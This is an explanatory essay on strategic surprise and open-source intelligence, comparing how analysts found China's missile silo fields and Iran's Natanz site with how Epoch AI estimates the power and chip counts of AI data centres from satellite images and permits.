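# Why outsiders see frontier AI capabilities less clearly than missiles or reactors

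## Strategic surprise and the promise of open sources

Open-source intelligence is analysis of information anyone may lawfully obtain, such as commercial satellite images, building permits, company filings, scientific papers and social media posts. Governments have long practised it, and private analysts have done so too since satellite images became cheap. Some have found missile silos and nuclear plants that governments wanted hidden. A few now apply similar methods to artificial intelligence, estimating the chips and power supply of the data centres where companies build their most capable systems. Scholars of intelligence have long asked how far better information can prevent strategic surprise. That question now extends to whether such work can warn a government of an important advance in AI.

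### What counts as a strategic surprise

A strategic surprise is a development that overturns decision makers' planning assumptions and forces a major response they had not prepared. The term comes from the study of war, where scholars often use it more narrowly. In *Strategic Surprise—Always?*, the Israeli military historian Azar Gat reserves it for a surprise at the very beginning of a war. Richard Betts, an American political scientist, defines it by the victim's failure to grasp whether, when, where or how an adversary will strike. *Non-State-Led Strategic Surprise and U.S. Foreign Policy* quotes Betts's definition but also points to the Iranian revolution of 1979, which ruined an American strategy for the Persian Gulf without any attack on the United States. INSS's *Strategic Surprise* reproduces the Israeli scholar Ariel Levite's definition, in which an actor suddenly realises that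 it has been working from a mistaken perception of a threat.

The broader usage suits AI better, since the surprising event might be a laboratory result with no attacker behind it.

### The orthodox school

The orthodox school holds that governments can reduce surprise but cannot abolish it, because signals are ambiguous and people misread or ignore them. In its founding text, *Pearl Harbor*, Wohlstetter (1962) asked how the United States could have had so many warnings in 1941 and still been unready for the Japanese attack. American intelligence could read secret Japanese codes, and Washington usually predicted Japan's diplomatic moves and military deployments correctly, so lack of access was a poor explanation.

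Wohlstetter, a historian at the RAND Corporation, explained the failure by distinguishing signals from noise. A signal is evidence that points to the event that is coming, and noise is evidence that points elsewhere. There was plenty of noise in 1941, including good evidence that Japan would advance southward or into Siberia. Several agencies each held some of the signals, but bureaucracy delayed some, security rules kept others from people who could have used them, and nobody at the centre put them all together. The pattern looks clear today because we know from the attack which evidence mattered.

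The economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote the book's foreword, saw the danger in "a poverty of expectations", meaning a fixation on a few familiar threats. He also observed, in a remark more about action than knowledge, that people rarely rise to an occasion until they are sure it has come, and by then it is usually too late (reprinted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise*, 2018).

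One case cannot show that surprise is unavoidable, but Betts (1978) made the general case in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, arguing against people who wanted to fix intelligence by reorganising it. He gave three reasons why analysts cannot reach certainty: the evidence is ambiguous, judgement is ambivalent, and the reforms that follow each failure fade. In his account, many of the errors are dilemmas with no cure. His notes contain an example in which a rule against one mistake would encourage the opposite one. A US Senate committee traced part of the failure to foresee the 1974 Cyprus crisis to officials who read the latest raw reports and neglected finished analysis. Before the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, officials had done the reverse, disregarding raw warning signs because finished analysis played down the chance of war.

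Betts drew two more examples from the 1973 war. Israel's command had thought an attack more likely in May of that year than it did in October. When no attack came in May, the chief of staff, David Elazar, lost the standing to challenge his intelligence officers, so he could not sway them later when he was right. After the war, reformers proposed new Israeli institutions, including a stronger research department in the foreign ministry and a central evaluation unit. Betts noted that each already had an American counterpart, yet American intelligence had also misjudged the war.

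Betts placed most of the blame on leaders, who often hear correct estimates and dismiss them. E-International Relations quotes him ranking decision makers first among the sources of the worst mistakes, followed by analysts and then the collectors of raw information. He held this view for decades. According to CIA's review of his later book, *Enemies of Intelligence*, he expects better analytic procedures to bring only marginal gains.

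The weak point is the sample, because scholars of intelligence mostly study disasters, which generate inquiries and declassified files. A successful warning may leave nothing to study, or may even look like a mistake. If analysts predict an attack and the enemy calls it off because it has lost surprise, the prediction turns out false. Betts noted this problem himself. Famous failures are therefore poor evidence of how often warning succeeds, so they give little support to any strong claim about what reform can achieve.

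### The reformist school

Reformists hold that better collection, organisation and use of information can prevent many surprises. They are more often called "revisionists", the name Betts gave Levite's side after Levite coined "orthodox school" in the 1980s for Betts and those who agreed with him. "Reformist" avoids confusion with the debate over Pearl Harbor, where historians use "orthodox" and "revisionist" differently. In The New York Review of Books, the orthodox blame the Army and Navy commanders in Hawaii, and the revisionists blame President Roosevelt. Wohlstetter counts as orthodox in both disputes, for unrelated reasons. The two camps on surprise are closer than their names suggest, since few reformists claim that a state can avert every surprise and few of the orthodox think that learning from failure is useless.

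The strongest evidence for the reformists comes from the attacks of 11 September 2001. In *I Spy a Problem* (2023), the Stanford political scientist Amy Zegart draws on a five-year study of declassified documents and on interviews with seventy-five current and former officials. She found twenty-three occasions on which the CIA or the FBI could have penetrated the plot and possibly stopped it, and she attributes every missed opportunity to organisation.

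Two of these misses involve the same two hijackers, Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi. By March 2000 the CIA had both men's full names, knew that al-Mihdhar had a multiple-entry U.S. visa, and knew that al-Hazmi was already in the country. Between fifty and sixty CIA officials had access to this information. For about a year and a half nobody put the men on the State Department's watchlist or told the FBI, largely because the CIA had never routinely watchlisted terrorists. The FBI learned of them nineteen days before the attacks and gave the search to one of its fifty-six field offices, at the lowest priority, under an agent who had just finished his first year. The two men had been living in San Diego under their real names, and anyone could have found them in the telephone directory.

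Ambiguity does not explain a watchlist that existed on paper but had no training or procedure behind it. An orthodox reader can object, with some force, that these two names stand out from thousands of others only in hindsight, but a different routine would have caught the men without anyone guessing the plot. Zegart also doubts that money was the obstacle. The agencies failed to adapt in the 1990s, when their budgets shrank by about a fifth, and in her judgement they are struggling to adapt again after two decades in which spending rose by 49 percent in real terms.

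Erik Dahl, a former naval intelligence officer, is harder to classify. His *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013) compares failures with successes, which partly corrects the lopsided sample. According to the review in Strategic Studies Quarterly, Dahl found that American intelligence had collected, analysed and presented relevant information before both Pearl Harbor and Midway, the battle of June 1942 in which the US Navy surprised the Japanese fleet. The difference was that Admiral Nimitz was receptive before Midway, while the commanders before Pearl Harbor had not been receptive to warnings of a carrier attack on Hawaii. For terrorist attacks, Dahl puts much more of the blame on a shortage of specific intelligence that officials could act on.

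Dahl therefore agrees with Betts about where warnings of conventional attack usually fail, but uses Midway to show that they can succeed. He was also among the reviewers in a roundtable at ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, who criticised the American belief that organisational reform will end intelligence failures.

### Open sources as a remedy

The reformist remedy that matters for AI is using open sources and private monitors to supply warnings that governments miss. Its supporters point first to satellite imagery, which has become cheap. More than five thousand satellites were in orbit when Zegart wrote in 2023, and according to one forecast, seventeen thousand more would be launched within a decade. Some commercial satellites can make out manhole covers. Others detect radio emissions, or work at night and through cloud, and groups of small ones pass over the same place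 several times a day. When the first American spy satellite returned pictures of the Soviet Union in 1960, a CIA official compared it to a floodlight switched on in a dark warehouse. Zegart compares commercial satellites to a video that never stops.

Online data extend the same reach to people. In an essay on the Hoover Institution's website, Zegart and Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA, recall that the best evidence of Russia's move into eastern Ukraine in 2014 came from photographs that Russian soldiers posted, with Ukrainian road signs in the background. They contrast this with the intelligence failure over Russia's interference in the 2016 American election. The campaign ran on public social media and reached more than 120 million Americans, yet intelligence agencies took at least two years to realise that it was aimed at the United States. Zegart and Morell conclude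 that open-source intelligence needs its own agency, because the CIA will always put secrets first.

Private analysts are the other part of the remedy. *Understanding Nuclear Threats* (Zegart, 2023), a briefing for the US energy secretary's advisory board, contrasts them with official agencies. Anyone can become one, from anywhere. They come from more varied backgrounds, work faster, and can share their findings with allies and the public because nothing is classified. This openness also has drawbacks. Peer review is voluntary, so mistakes can spread before anyone corrects them, and adversaries can plant false evidence or learn from published findings what to hide next time.

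Open sources are an odd remedy for the failures that the school treats as its best cases. The CIA had the hijackers' names before September 11, and Washington had decoded Japanese cables before Pearl Harbor, so more information would have done little in either case. The case for open sources rests on other episodes, such as the 2016 election, when the evidence was public but the agencies were looking elsewhere, or the terrorist plots for which Dahl found collection too thin.

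Zegart also argues that nuclear weapons were "born secret" inside governments, whereas today's technologies are born open because they come from private firms that sell to the world. This is only half true of AI, because a company can sell one model to everybody while keeping secret a better one and the method that produced it.

### What produces a frontier model

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. It is stored as a very large file of numbers, called parameters, which a training process adjusts over weeks or months until the model performs well. Making it takes compute, algorithms and data.

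Compute is the AI computing power that a developer has or uses. Analysts often express it in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a common AI processor) that would match the computing power of a given collection of chips. Algorithms are the methods that turn computing power into capability, including the model's internal design and how it is trained. Data are the material the model learns from, including text, computer code, images, examples that experts write for training, and practice problems that software can mark automatically.

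Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute, and it varies between developers. If a new training method halves the compute needed for a given result, a company with 100,000 H100-equivalents can do what previously took 200,000, with no change to its buildings or its electricity bill.

So the inputs are an imperfect guide to what a model can do, even for its developer, who usually finds out by testing it. In a capability evaluation, the developer or outside testers give the model tasks, such as repairing a faulty program or breaking into a practice computer network, and record how often it succeeds. The score depends on the tools and time the testers allow, and a low score may mean only that they did not try hard enough to draw the ability out.

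### Three steps of warning

A warning succeeds only if the activity leaves a trace that outsiders can observe, someone interprets the trace correctly, and a decision maker acts on the interpretation.

*Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) divides warning somewhat differently, into analysis, communication within the organisation, and the receptiveness of leaders. It groups detection with analysis, but separating them matters for AI because analysts cannot interpret what leaves no trace. Communication can be part of the last step, since people cannot act on a warning they never receive.

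A warning succeeds only if every step does, so the chances multiply. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a missile programme leaves a trace 90 percent of the time, analysts read traces correctly half the time, and leaders act on half of the correct readings. The chance of a successful warning is then 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 22 percent. Perfect collection would raise it only to 25 percent, while perfect analysts and leaders would raise it to 90 percent. This is the situation Betts describes. If the activity left a trace only 20 percent of the time, the chance would fall to 5 percent, and even perfect analysts and leaders could raise it only to 20 percent.

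The last step can fail even when the others go well. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, American intelligence described the coming attack in great detail, and the Biden administration believed the warning. The French and German governments did not, which Ikani attributes partly to their memory of false American claims about Iraq's weapons. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to leave overland. On the Hamas attack on Israel of 7 October 2023, *Bringing Politics Back In* (2024) makes a related argument that political leaders' worldviews and priorities determine whether they challenge, discount or ignore warnings.

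Observers disagree about which step in tracking AI is weakest. Analysts who track chips, construction sites and power lines argue that outsiders can watch AI through its infrastructure, since training a frontier model takes a great deal of hardware. Sceptics answer that the decisive facts, such as a better training method or an unpublished test score, stay inside the company. Others think surprise comes more from ignoring evidence than from lacking it, and cite the alarm over the Chinese developer DeepSeek in January 2025. Supporters of disclosure rules, outside testers and whistleblower protection conclude that any remedy must obtain information from inside the companies.

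## How open sources find missile silos and reactors

The best evidence for the reformist remedy comes from nuclear weapons programmes. In the summer of 2021, analysts using commercial satellite images found that China was building more than 200 silos, the underground shafts that store and launch intercontinental ballistic missiles. Until then, China had only about 20 silos for missiles of that range.

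### China's silo fields

Decker Eveleth, a former fellow at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California, made the first find by studying images. He and Jeffrey Lewis, the centre's expert on China's nuclear forces, had already worked on a list of the units and bases of China's rocket force. According to The Washington Post's *China is building more than 100 new missile silos* (2021), they spent weeks examining north-western China before spotting scores of nearly identical construction sites in the desert near Yumen, in Gansu province. The Pentagon had reported that China seemed to be considering silos for a newer missile, but had not publicly identified the field near Yumen.

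In *Chinese ICBM Silos*, Lewis and Eveleth (2021) explained why sharper pictures would not have helped at first. One high-resolution image covers about 30 square miles and the Yumen site covers about 700, so a full view would take more than twenty images. The analysts would also have to know where to look first. The company Planet photographs wide areas almost daily with small satellites called Doves, and each pixel in their images covers 3 metres by 3 metres of ground.

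A missile silo is barely visible in satellite images at 3 metres per pixel, because a 6-metre shaft is only two pixels wide. But Chinese builders put a large shelter over each shaft to keep out cold and sand and to hide the work from satellites, and these shelters revealed the silos. In *A Closer Look at China's Missile Silo Construction*, the Federation of American Scientists measured the most common type of shelter at 4,125 square metres, or about 460 pixels.

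Analysts knew what the shelters were for because they had seen the same kind at Jilantai, a training area for China's rocket force, where parts of a silo lay in the open beside a shelter. Both sites also switched from solid shelters to inflatable domes as construction went on. The first four shelters at Jilantai were solid and the next ten were domes, while at Yumen the first eleven were solid and the rest were domes.

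Other features also suggested missile silos. Some images showed circular pits before the shelters went up. Each site lay about 3 kilometres from its nearest neighbour, and trenches, presumably for communications cables, ran from each apparent launch control centre to ten silos. Regular spacing alone proves little, because wind turbines also stand in patterns. Arise News' *China building second nuclear missiles base, analysts say* reported that a Chinese state tabloid had suggested the sites were foundations for a wind farm. The Federation of American Scientists found turbine sites elsewhere in China with a similar pattern, but they stood much closer together, and sharper images showed small structures unlike the shelters.

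The Post reported 119 sites, and Lewis and Eveleth soon counted 120. They first dated the start of construction to after February 2021, but corrected this when older images showed work from March 2020. The field had therefore been visible for about fifteen months before anyone reported it, although most of the building happened in the last few of those months.

In late July Matt Korda and Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists announced a second field near Hami, about 380 kilometres from Yumen. They projected about 110 silos from the grid, since only 14 domes and 19 prepared sites were visible, according to The War Zone's *China Increasing Its Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Silos By A Factor Of Ten*. On 12 August the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute reported a third field, in Inner Mongolia. *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered* (Bugos and Masterson,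 2021) lists at least 29 silos there. The analysts' projections held up well. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) lists 120 silos at Yumen, 110 at Hami and 90 in the third field, which it calls Yulin.

US Strategic Command, which controls American nuclear forces, responded to the discoveries by writing that the public "has discovered what we have been saying all along", according to BusinessWorld. Its commander, Admiral Charles Richard, had told Congress in April 2021 of a "breathtaking expansion" in China, and in August he called the buildup a "strategic breakout". Secretary of State Antony Blinken told Asian foreign ministers that China was departing sharply from its old strategy, and Republicans in Congress demanded faster modernisation of American nuclear weapons. The discoveries probably surprised the public more than they surprised the Pentagon.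 Their main contribution was evidence that allies, legislators and journalists could inspect.

Later evidence showed that the sites were for missile silos. By late 2021, builders had removed more than forty shelters at the fields and at Jilantai, and the Federation of American Scientists could see what looked like silo hatches on raised mounds, with small service buildings and roads wide enough for missile trucks to turn. In December 2025, the Pentagon's annual report on China gave the location and layout of the three fields for the first time, according to The Washington Times (2025). China has not confirmed any of this, and Liang (2026), in *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*, found no acknowledgement of the buildup in the arms control paper Beijing published in November 2025.

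The analysts did less well on what would go into the silos. Lewis and Eveleth thought the likely missile was the DF-41, which can carry several warheads. The Pentagon now believes that China has loaded more than 100 of the silos with older DF-31-class missiles. Lewis also leaned strongly towards a "shell game", in which China would move a few missiles among many silos so that an enemy would not know which to hit, while Eveleth took no side. The United States once planned such a scheme, with 4,600 shelters for 200 missiles. Having about a third of the silos full would be consistent with a shell game, but also with China still filling them.

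### Natanz and a false alarm in Tehran

Commercial imagery confirmed and corrected a tip about Natanz, the site where Iran enriches uranium. The National Council of Resistance of Iran, an opposition group, named Natanz and a second site, Arak, at a press conference in Washington on 14 August 2002, according to its *Information on Two Top Secret Nuclear Sites of the Iranian Regime* (2002). It described Natanz as a plant for making reactor fuel.

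The Institute for Science and International Security (2002), a private research group in Washington, used the tip to find both sites and bought satellite images of them, which CNN reported on 12 December. It concluded that Arak was a plant for heavy water, which some reactors need. The buildings at Natanz did not look right for making fuel, and the institute thought the site was possibly a uranium enrichment plant, which can also make material for bombs. It thought such a plant would most likely use gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to concentrate the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The Arms Control Association noted that the institute relied on images alone for Arak, but on images and "other sources" for Natanz.

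American intelligence agencies seem to have known about Natanz first. According to reporting by the journalist Mark Hibbs, summarised on the nuclear weapons blog Arms Control Wonk (2007), they had suspected for about a year, from imagery and records of what Iran was buying, that the site was an enrichment plant. In mid-2002 they gave its coordinates to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2012) places that briefing nearly three months before the press conference.

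Inspectors had to go inside to settle the matter. The IAEA's director planned a visit in December 2002, but Iran cancelled it. Iran's president acknowledged a programme to make nuclear fuel in February 2003. By then, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Iran Nuclear Update 2003* (2003), Iran had installed over 100 of about 1,000 planned centrifuge casings in a pilot plant, next to a commercial plant designed for more than 50,000 centrifuges. Satellite images could not have shown how many casings were installed.

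In 2015 the same opposition group tried to derail the nuclear deal with Iran by announcing that a Tehran company was hiding a nuclear facility in the basement of its office. Zegart's *Today, Everyone's a Nuclear Spy*, in Defense One, describes how Lewis's team refuted the claim within a week. The company was real, with employees on LinkedIn, and made secure documents such as national identity cards. Satellite images showed no construction at the office while Iran was supposedly building the facility. They also showed none of the ventilation systems or electrical substations seen at Iran's enrichment sites. A three-dimensional model showed the building was too small for the machinery.

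The group's photograph of a lead door, which supposedly proved that radioactive material was behind it, had come from a commercial Iranian website, and Iran's known enrichment sites had no lead doors. The team also used social media and a location app to find a man who had visited the company. He told them that it regularly brought foreign contractors into the office, which would be odd for a company hiding a secret plant below.

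Imagery played only a supporting part here. A satellite might miss a basement, and a photograph that shows no construction is weak evidence that nothing is underground. The refutation was convincing because several independent checks agreed. The case also shows that an informant's record guarantees little, since this group had been right about Natanz's location, wrong about its purpose, and wrong altogether in 2015.

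### What imagery misses

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a large building at Al Kibar, in eastern Syria near the Euphrates. No private analyst had publicly identified it as a nuclear site. In April 2008 American officials told reporters that it had been a nearly finished reactor for making plutonium, which Syria had built with North Korean help. Outer walls and a false roof hid the outline that analysts would have recognised from North Korea's own reactor. Buried pipes brought cooling water from the river, so there was no cooling tower.

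American agencies had noticed the building at Al Kibar, Syria, in satellite images before 2007. It was visible because it was large, fixed and took years to build, but they could not tell what it was for because Syria had removed the features that distinguish a reactor from other large buildings. Photographs taken inside later showed them a reactor under construction. Private analysts located the site in commercial images in October 2007, after news of Israel's raid had told them roughly where to look. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was very likely a reactor, which Syria denied.

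Analysts publish the sites they find, and nobody can count the sites that no one has found, so a list of successful finds is weak evidence of how often open sources succeed. This bias is the reverse of the one Betts noted in studies of surprise attack.

Outsiders also see things that are not there. Zegart gives the examples of a livestock pen that resembled an Indian nuclear test site and a hotel's round foundation that looked like the start of a nuclear facility. In 2011 a group of Georgetown University students and their professor suggested that China was hiding thousands more warheads in tunnels than American intelligence had estimated. They were wrong, but their work led to congressional hearings and forced officials to spend time defending accurate estimates.

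Correctly identifying missile silos still leaves open the largest questions about a nuclear force, including how many warheads it has. China's 320 new silos would hold 320 warheads if each contained a DF-31 with one warhead, or 960 if each contained a DF-41 with three. They would hold far fewer if China moved a small number of missiles among them and left the rest empty. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that China has about 620 warheads in all. They cannot reach that total from the missiles, submarines and bombers they can observe unless they assign up to 160 warheads to the new silos, so they depend on the Pentagon's figure, for which the Pentagon publishes little evidence.

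Secret sources have led to poor estimates of China's nuclear arsenal. In 1984 the US Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994. In 2020 the Pentagon put the number in the low 200s.

It is even harder to tell whether a silo is ready for use. Korda (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* that his team had not found enough evidence in commercial images to support the Pentagon's claim that China had loaded more than 100 silos. Kristensen and colleagues later checked several companies' images and still saw no widespread loading, although crews may have loaded missiles when no commercial satellite was overhead. Even a loaded missile might not carry a warhead, since China is thought to store nearly all its warheads separately. In the spring of 2024, the analysts saw covers over more than thirty finished silos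 at Yumen. They interpreted the covers as a sign of repairs because American intelligence had already reported that corruption had left some silos with lids that did not work properly.

The same images support opposite accounts of China's intentions. The Pentagon sees the silos and new early-warning satellites as evidence that China intends to launch its missiles before incoming ones land. Kristensen and colleagues reply that China could build both without changing its strategy, because silos and warning systems also protect a force meant only for retaliation.

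### Why weapons programmes are visible

The silo fields were visible because they are large, fixed and slow to build, which has little to do with the analysts' skill. Yumen alone covers 1,110 square kilometres. When Richard warned of China's expansion in his testimony, he also mentioned mobile launchers, which China can easily hide from satellites. Slow construction gives satellites many chances to photograph a site. Work on the fields began in 2020 and was still under way at all three in 2026. In the case of Natanz, according to Arms Control Wonk (2006), the Americans briefed the IAEA at the best moment for buying incriminating pictures. Iran was then building large underground halls, which it later covered with earth.

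A missile silo, with its deep shaft, heavy hatch and road for missile trucks, also has only one purpose. China's armed forces increasingly build to standard layouts, so anyone who has understood one base can recognise the next.

Nuclear weapons require scarce materials that governments control and partly account for, so outsiders can roughly estimate how many warheads a country could build, even when they cannot see the warheads. In 2023 the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, estimated that China had about 14 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 2.9 tonnes of separated plutonium available for weapons. According to Kristensen and colleagues, that could support about 1,000 warheads by 2030, but adding another thousand by 2035 would require new material, and therefore reactors and reprocessing plants, which are large and slow to build. This way of estimating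 has become less reliable for China, which has not reported its plutonium stocks to the IAEA since 2017.

These advantages may not last. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Herzog, 2025) describes a formal model of a race between technologies that help states build nuclear weapons and technologies that help others detect them. When AI speeds up the first group while detection improves only in steps, the model produces a wider range of cases in which nobody can be sure of spotting a weapons programme. That result follows largely from the assumed growth rates, so it is a warning about what could happen, not a measured trend.

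### A general test of observability

Some of these features also appear in technologies other than nuclear weapons. In *Dual Use Deception*, the American political scientists Vaynman and Volpe compare technologies to explain why states manage to limit some weapons by treaty and fail with others. They argue that success depends heavily on two properties of the technology.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use of a technology. It is high when military versions look different, when states develop and deploy them differently, and when converting a civilian version takes a long time. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Wide integration makes it riskier for a state to let inspectors in. An inspector at a shipyard may learn secrets about many ships besides the ones a treaty covers, whereas an inspector at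 a uranium plant learns little about the host's tanks or aircraft.

Vaynman and Volpe coded 24 kinds of weapon and weapon platform, and gave some of them different codes for different periods. The table shows an example of each combination.

| | Few uses (low integration) | Many uses (high integration) |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to distinguish** | Long-range rockets since 1970: treaties, at first without inspections | Warships: treaties that states checked with their own intelligence |
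| **Military use hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology: a treaty with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons: proposals but no treaty |

Rockets are the most useful case for judging the theory because space rockets and missiles became easier to tell apart. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force, so the Americans asked for extensive inspections, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known launch centres, while missiles stood in silos. The Americans dropped their demand for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

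Other scholars credit better spy satellites for that agreement. Vaynman and Volpe respond that a 1971 American intelligence estimate attributed the new clarity to differences between the rockets and their launch facilities, not to better cameras. Both factors seem to have mattered at Yumen. Silos had looked unlike civilian structures for half a century, but private analysts could not search a whole desert for them until a company sold cheap images of it almost every day.

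Nuclear plants are harder to assess, because the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material. An American official said in 1967 that states could often locate nuclear facilities on their own, but "what goes on in those facilities is usually impossible to determine without inspection". The same was true of Iran's Natanz enrichment site in 2002.

The theory concerns treaties, and warning of a surprise requires a little more. An observer has to ask whether the activity leaves a trace, whether the trace reveals its purpose and, if not, whether the owner would let anyone inside. Silos leave traces that reveal their purpose, so outsiders don't need to be let in. Natanz left a clear trace, but its purpose was ambiguous until inspectors resolved it. Syria disguised the purpose of its reactor and never intended to let anyone inside.

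Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the worst category, which they call the "dead zone". They expect military AI systems to look like civilian ones, with any sign of their purpose hidden in the software, and they expect states to refuse access to algorithms that also run much of their economy and armed forces. This extrapolates from their data, which cover weapons and weapon platforms and deliberately leave out technologies that merely improve other weapons, which is how they describe AI. They also ask whether an observer can tell a military system from a civilian one, but a strategic surprise in AI could come from how capable a system is, whoever owns it. Capability depends partly on compute, and the data centres that supply it are as large and as fixed as a silo field.

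## The case that AI can be watched through its data centres

Developers train frontier models on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and nearly all the electricity the chips use turns into heat. The data centres therefore need large power connections and cooling plants, which mostly stand outdoors where satellites can photograph them. People who want to watch AI through its infrastructure argue that a frontier developer cannot hide such a building, just as China could not hide a missile silo field.

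Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, publishes the most detailed public measurements of AI data centres. In late November 2026 its database covered 96 of them, with a combined 15.1 gigawatts (GW) of IT power, the power that the computing equipment alone can draw. Cooling and other overheads brought the total to 19.6 GW, compared with New York City's peak demand of about 11 GW. The largest site by power, Amazon's at New Carlisle in Indiana, had 1,037 megawatts (MW) of IT power. The largest by compute, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, had computing power equivalent to about 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips.

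Sites of this size are useful for warning because they take time to build. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), the sites it then tracked needed between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW, including owners' projections. If training runs kept growing at the same rate, the largest run in late 2027 could use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents. A company or state that wanted to get ahead through scale alone would have to build in plain view for a year or more, and its rivals would have that long to react.

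Data centres also leave a paper trail that silos do not. Owners need permits from local authorities and power from a grid operator, and many advertise their projects to investors and customers. Observers need to know only how much computing power exists and where, so the argument does not depend on telling military AI from civilian AI, which Vaynman and Volpe thought nearly impossible.

### Finding and recognising a site

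Epoch AI's *Methodology* says that leads usually come from company announcements, news reports, social media posts and other organisations' databases. For example, its analysts learned from The New York Times that Amazon had data centres in Mississippi. Knowing that some were in Madison County, they searched satellite images of the county and found a large area of freshly cleared land with big buildings on it. The buildings matched an Amazon data centre they had already identified in Indiana, much as the shelters at Yumen matched those at Jilantai.

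Analysts looking for one site sometimes find another. While searching for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre in a business park at New Albany, Ohio, they found buildings belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

From above, a data centre can look like a warehouse or a factory. Epoch AI identifies data centres by looking for cooling equipment, backup generators and an electrical substation together. The cooling units are usually rectangular boxes with fans on top, either on the roof or around the building. Backup generators, which mostly burn diesel, stand in a row along the side and sometimes have visible exhaust stacks. A substation connects the site to the grid. In the United States it looks like a grey slab covered in boxes and cables, but in China it is often inside a building, and only the cables coming out reveal it.

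Analysts can use free, frequent images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites to date when land was cleared and a roof went on, but these images are too coarse to show cooling fans. To count the fans, analysts need pixels of about 30 centimetres or less, so they buy sharper images or pay for a satellite to take new ones. They also use video and thermal images from drones, which help to show whether a site is running.

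Permits can help outsiders estimate a data centre's power demand. Diesel generators pollute the air, so a data centre normally needs an air quality permit, and the application gives the number of generators and the power of each. Backup capacity often equals the site's peak demand, though the largest AI sites increasingly have much less. Public records vary widely from place to place. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI on how it deals with this by combining land-use maps, permits for gas turbines and images of cooling equipment.

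### Estimating power and chips

A data centre's cooling plant has to remove the heat from everything inside the building, so its size indicates how much power the building can use. Epoch AI gathered the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a statistical model to them. The model uses features visible in an image to predict how much heat a unit can remove: the type of cooling, the number and diameter of its fans, and its floor space. Two formulas then convert the cooling capacity into the amount of power the building can use.

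IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from sources other than the computing equipment, such as lights and power supplies. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of the whole site's power to its IT power, and peak PUE is that ratio at full capacity. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else unless it has better evidence.

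One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From this the model predicts 210.5 MW of cooling, or about 30 MW per tower. A permit document provides an independent check. It lists the cooling capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute. The industry counts 3 gallons per minute as one "cooling tower ton", which removes 4,396 watts of heat, so the permitted capacity is 48,160 tons, or about 212 MW. This is within 1 percent of the model's figure. Cooling capacity is between IT power and total facility power, so with a peak PUE of 1.2, the building's IT power is between about 175 and 210 MW.

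Epoch AI then works out which chips use that power. Companies sometimes disclose the type and number. Otherwise, Epoch AI infers the type from who owns the building and when it opened. It estimates which companies bought which chips in each quarter, and assumes that chips go into service one quarter after their sale. It therefore infers that a Microsoft building that began operating by the second quarter of 2025 holds Nvidia B200s. Once it has the chip type, it calculates the number of chips from the building's power.

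Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The server overhead covers the ordinary processors, memory and networking that share a machine with the AI chips, and the IT overhead covers the remaining computing equipment. Together they come to a factor of 1.74 in one of Nvidia's main server designs, and Epoch AI uses the same factor for other companies' servers.

Suppose a site has 100 MW of IT power and its chips draw 1.2 kilowatts each. Each chip then accounts for 1.2 × 1.74 = 2.088 kilowatts of that power, so the site has about 48,000 chips (100,000 ÷ 2.088). The last formula converts this chip count into a common unit.

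H100-equivalents = number of chips × operations per second per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

A site's capacity in H100-equivalents is the total peak speed of its chips divided by the peak speed of one H100. Both speeds are for calculations with 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format that Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs use. Nvidia's B200, which draws about 1.2 kilowatts in its densest servers, is roughly 2.5 times as fast as an H100. If the 48,000 chips are B200s, the site has about 120,000 H100-equivalents.

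The choice of chip matters as much as the power estimate. Compute per unit of power, calculated from Epoch AI's figures, varies widely between owners.

| Site | Main chips | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | Nvidia | 636 | 769,000 | 1,210 |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | Nvidia | 946 | 1,112,000 | 1,180 |
| Google Omaha | Google | 237 | 199,000 | 840 |
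| Amazon New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Huawei Horinger, China | Huawei | 170 | 81,000 | 480 |

An analyst who mistook a building full of Huawei chips for one full of Nvidia's latest would overstate its compute about two and a half times, even if their estimate of its power were exactly right. Analysts identify the chips from sales records, company reports and the assumption that firms install what they have recently bought, with almost no help from satellite images.

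### Accuracy and coverage

Epoch AI judges that an estimate of IT power falls within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. For a site estimated to have 100 MW and 48,000 chips, that range is about 71 to 140 MW, or about 34,000 to 67,000 chips.

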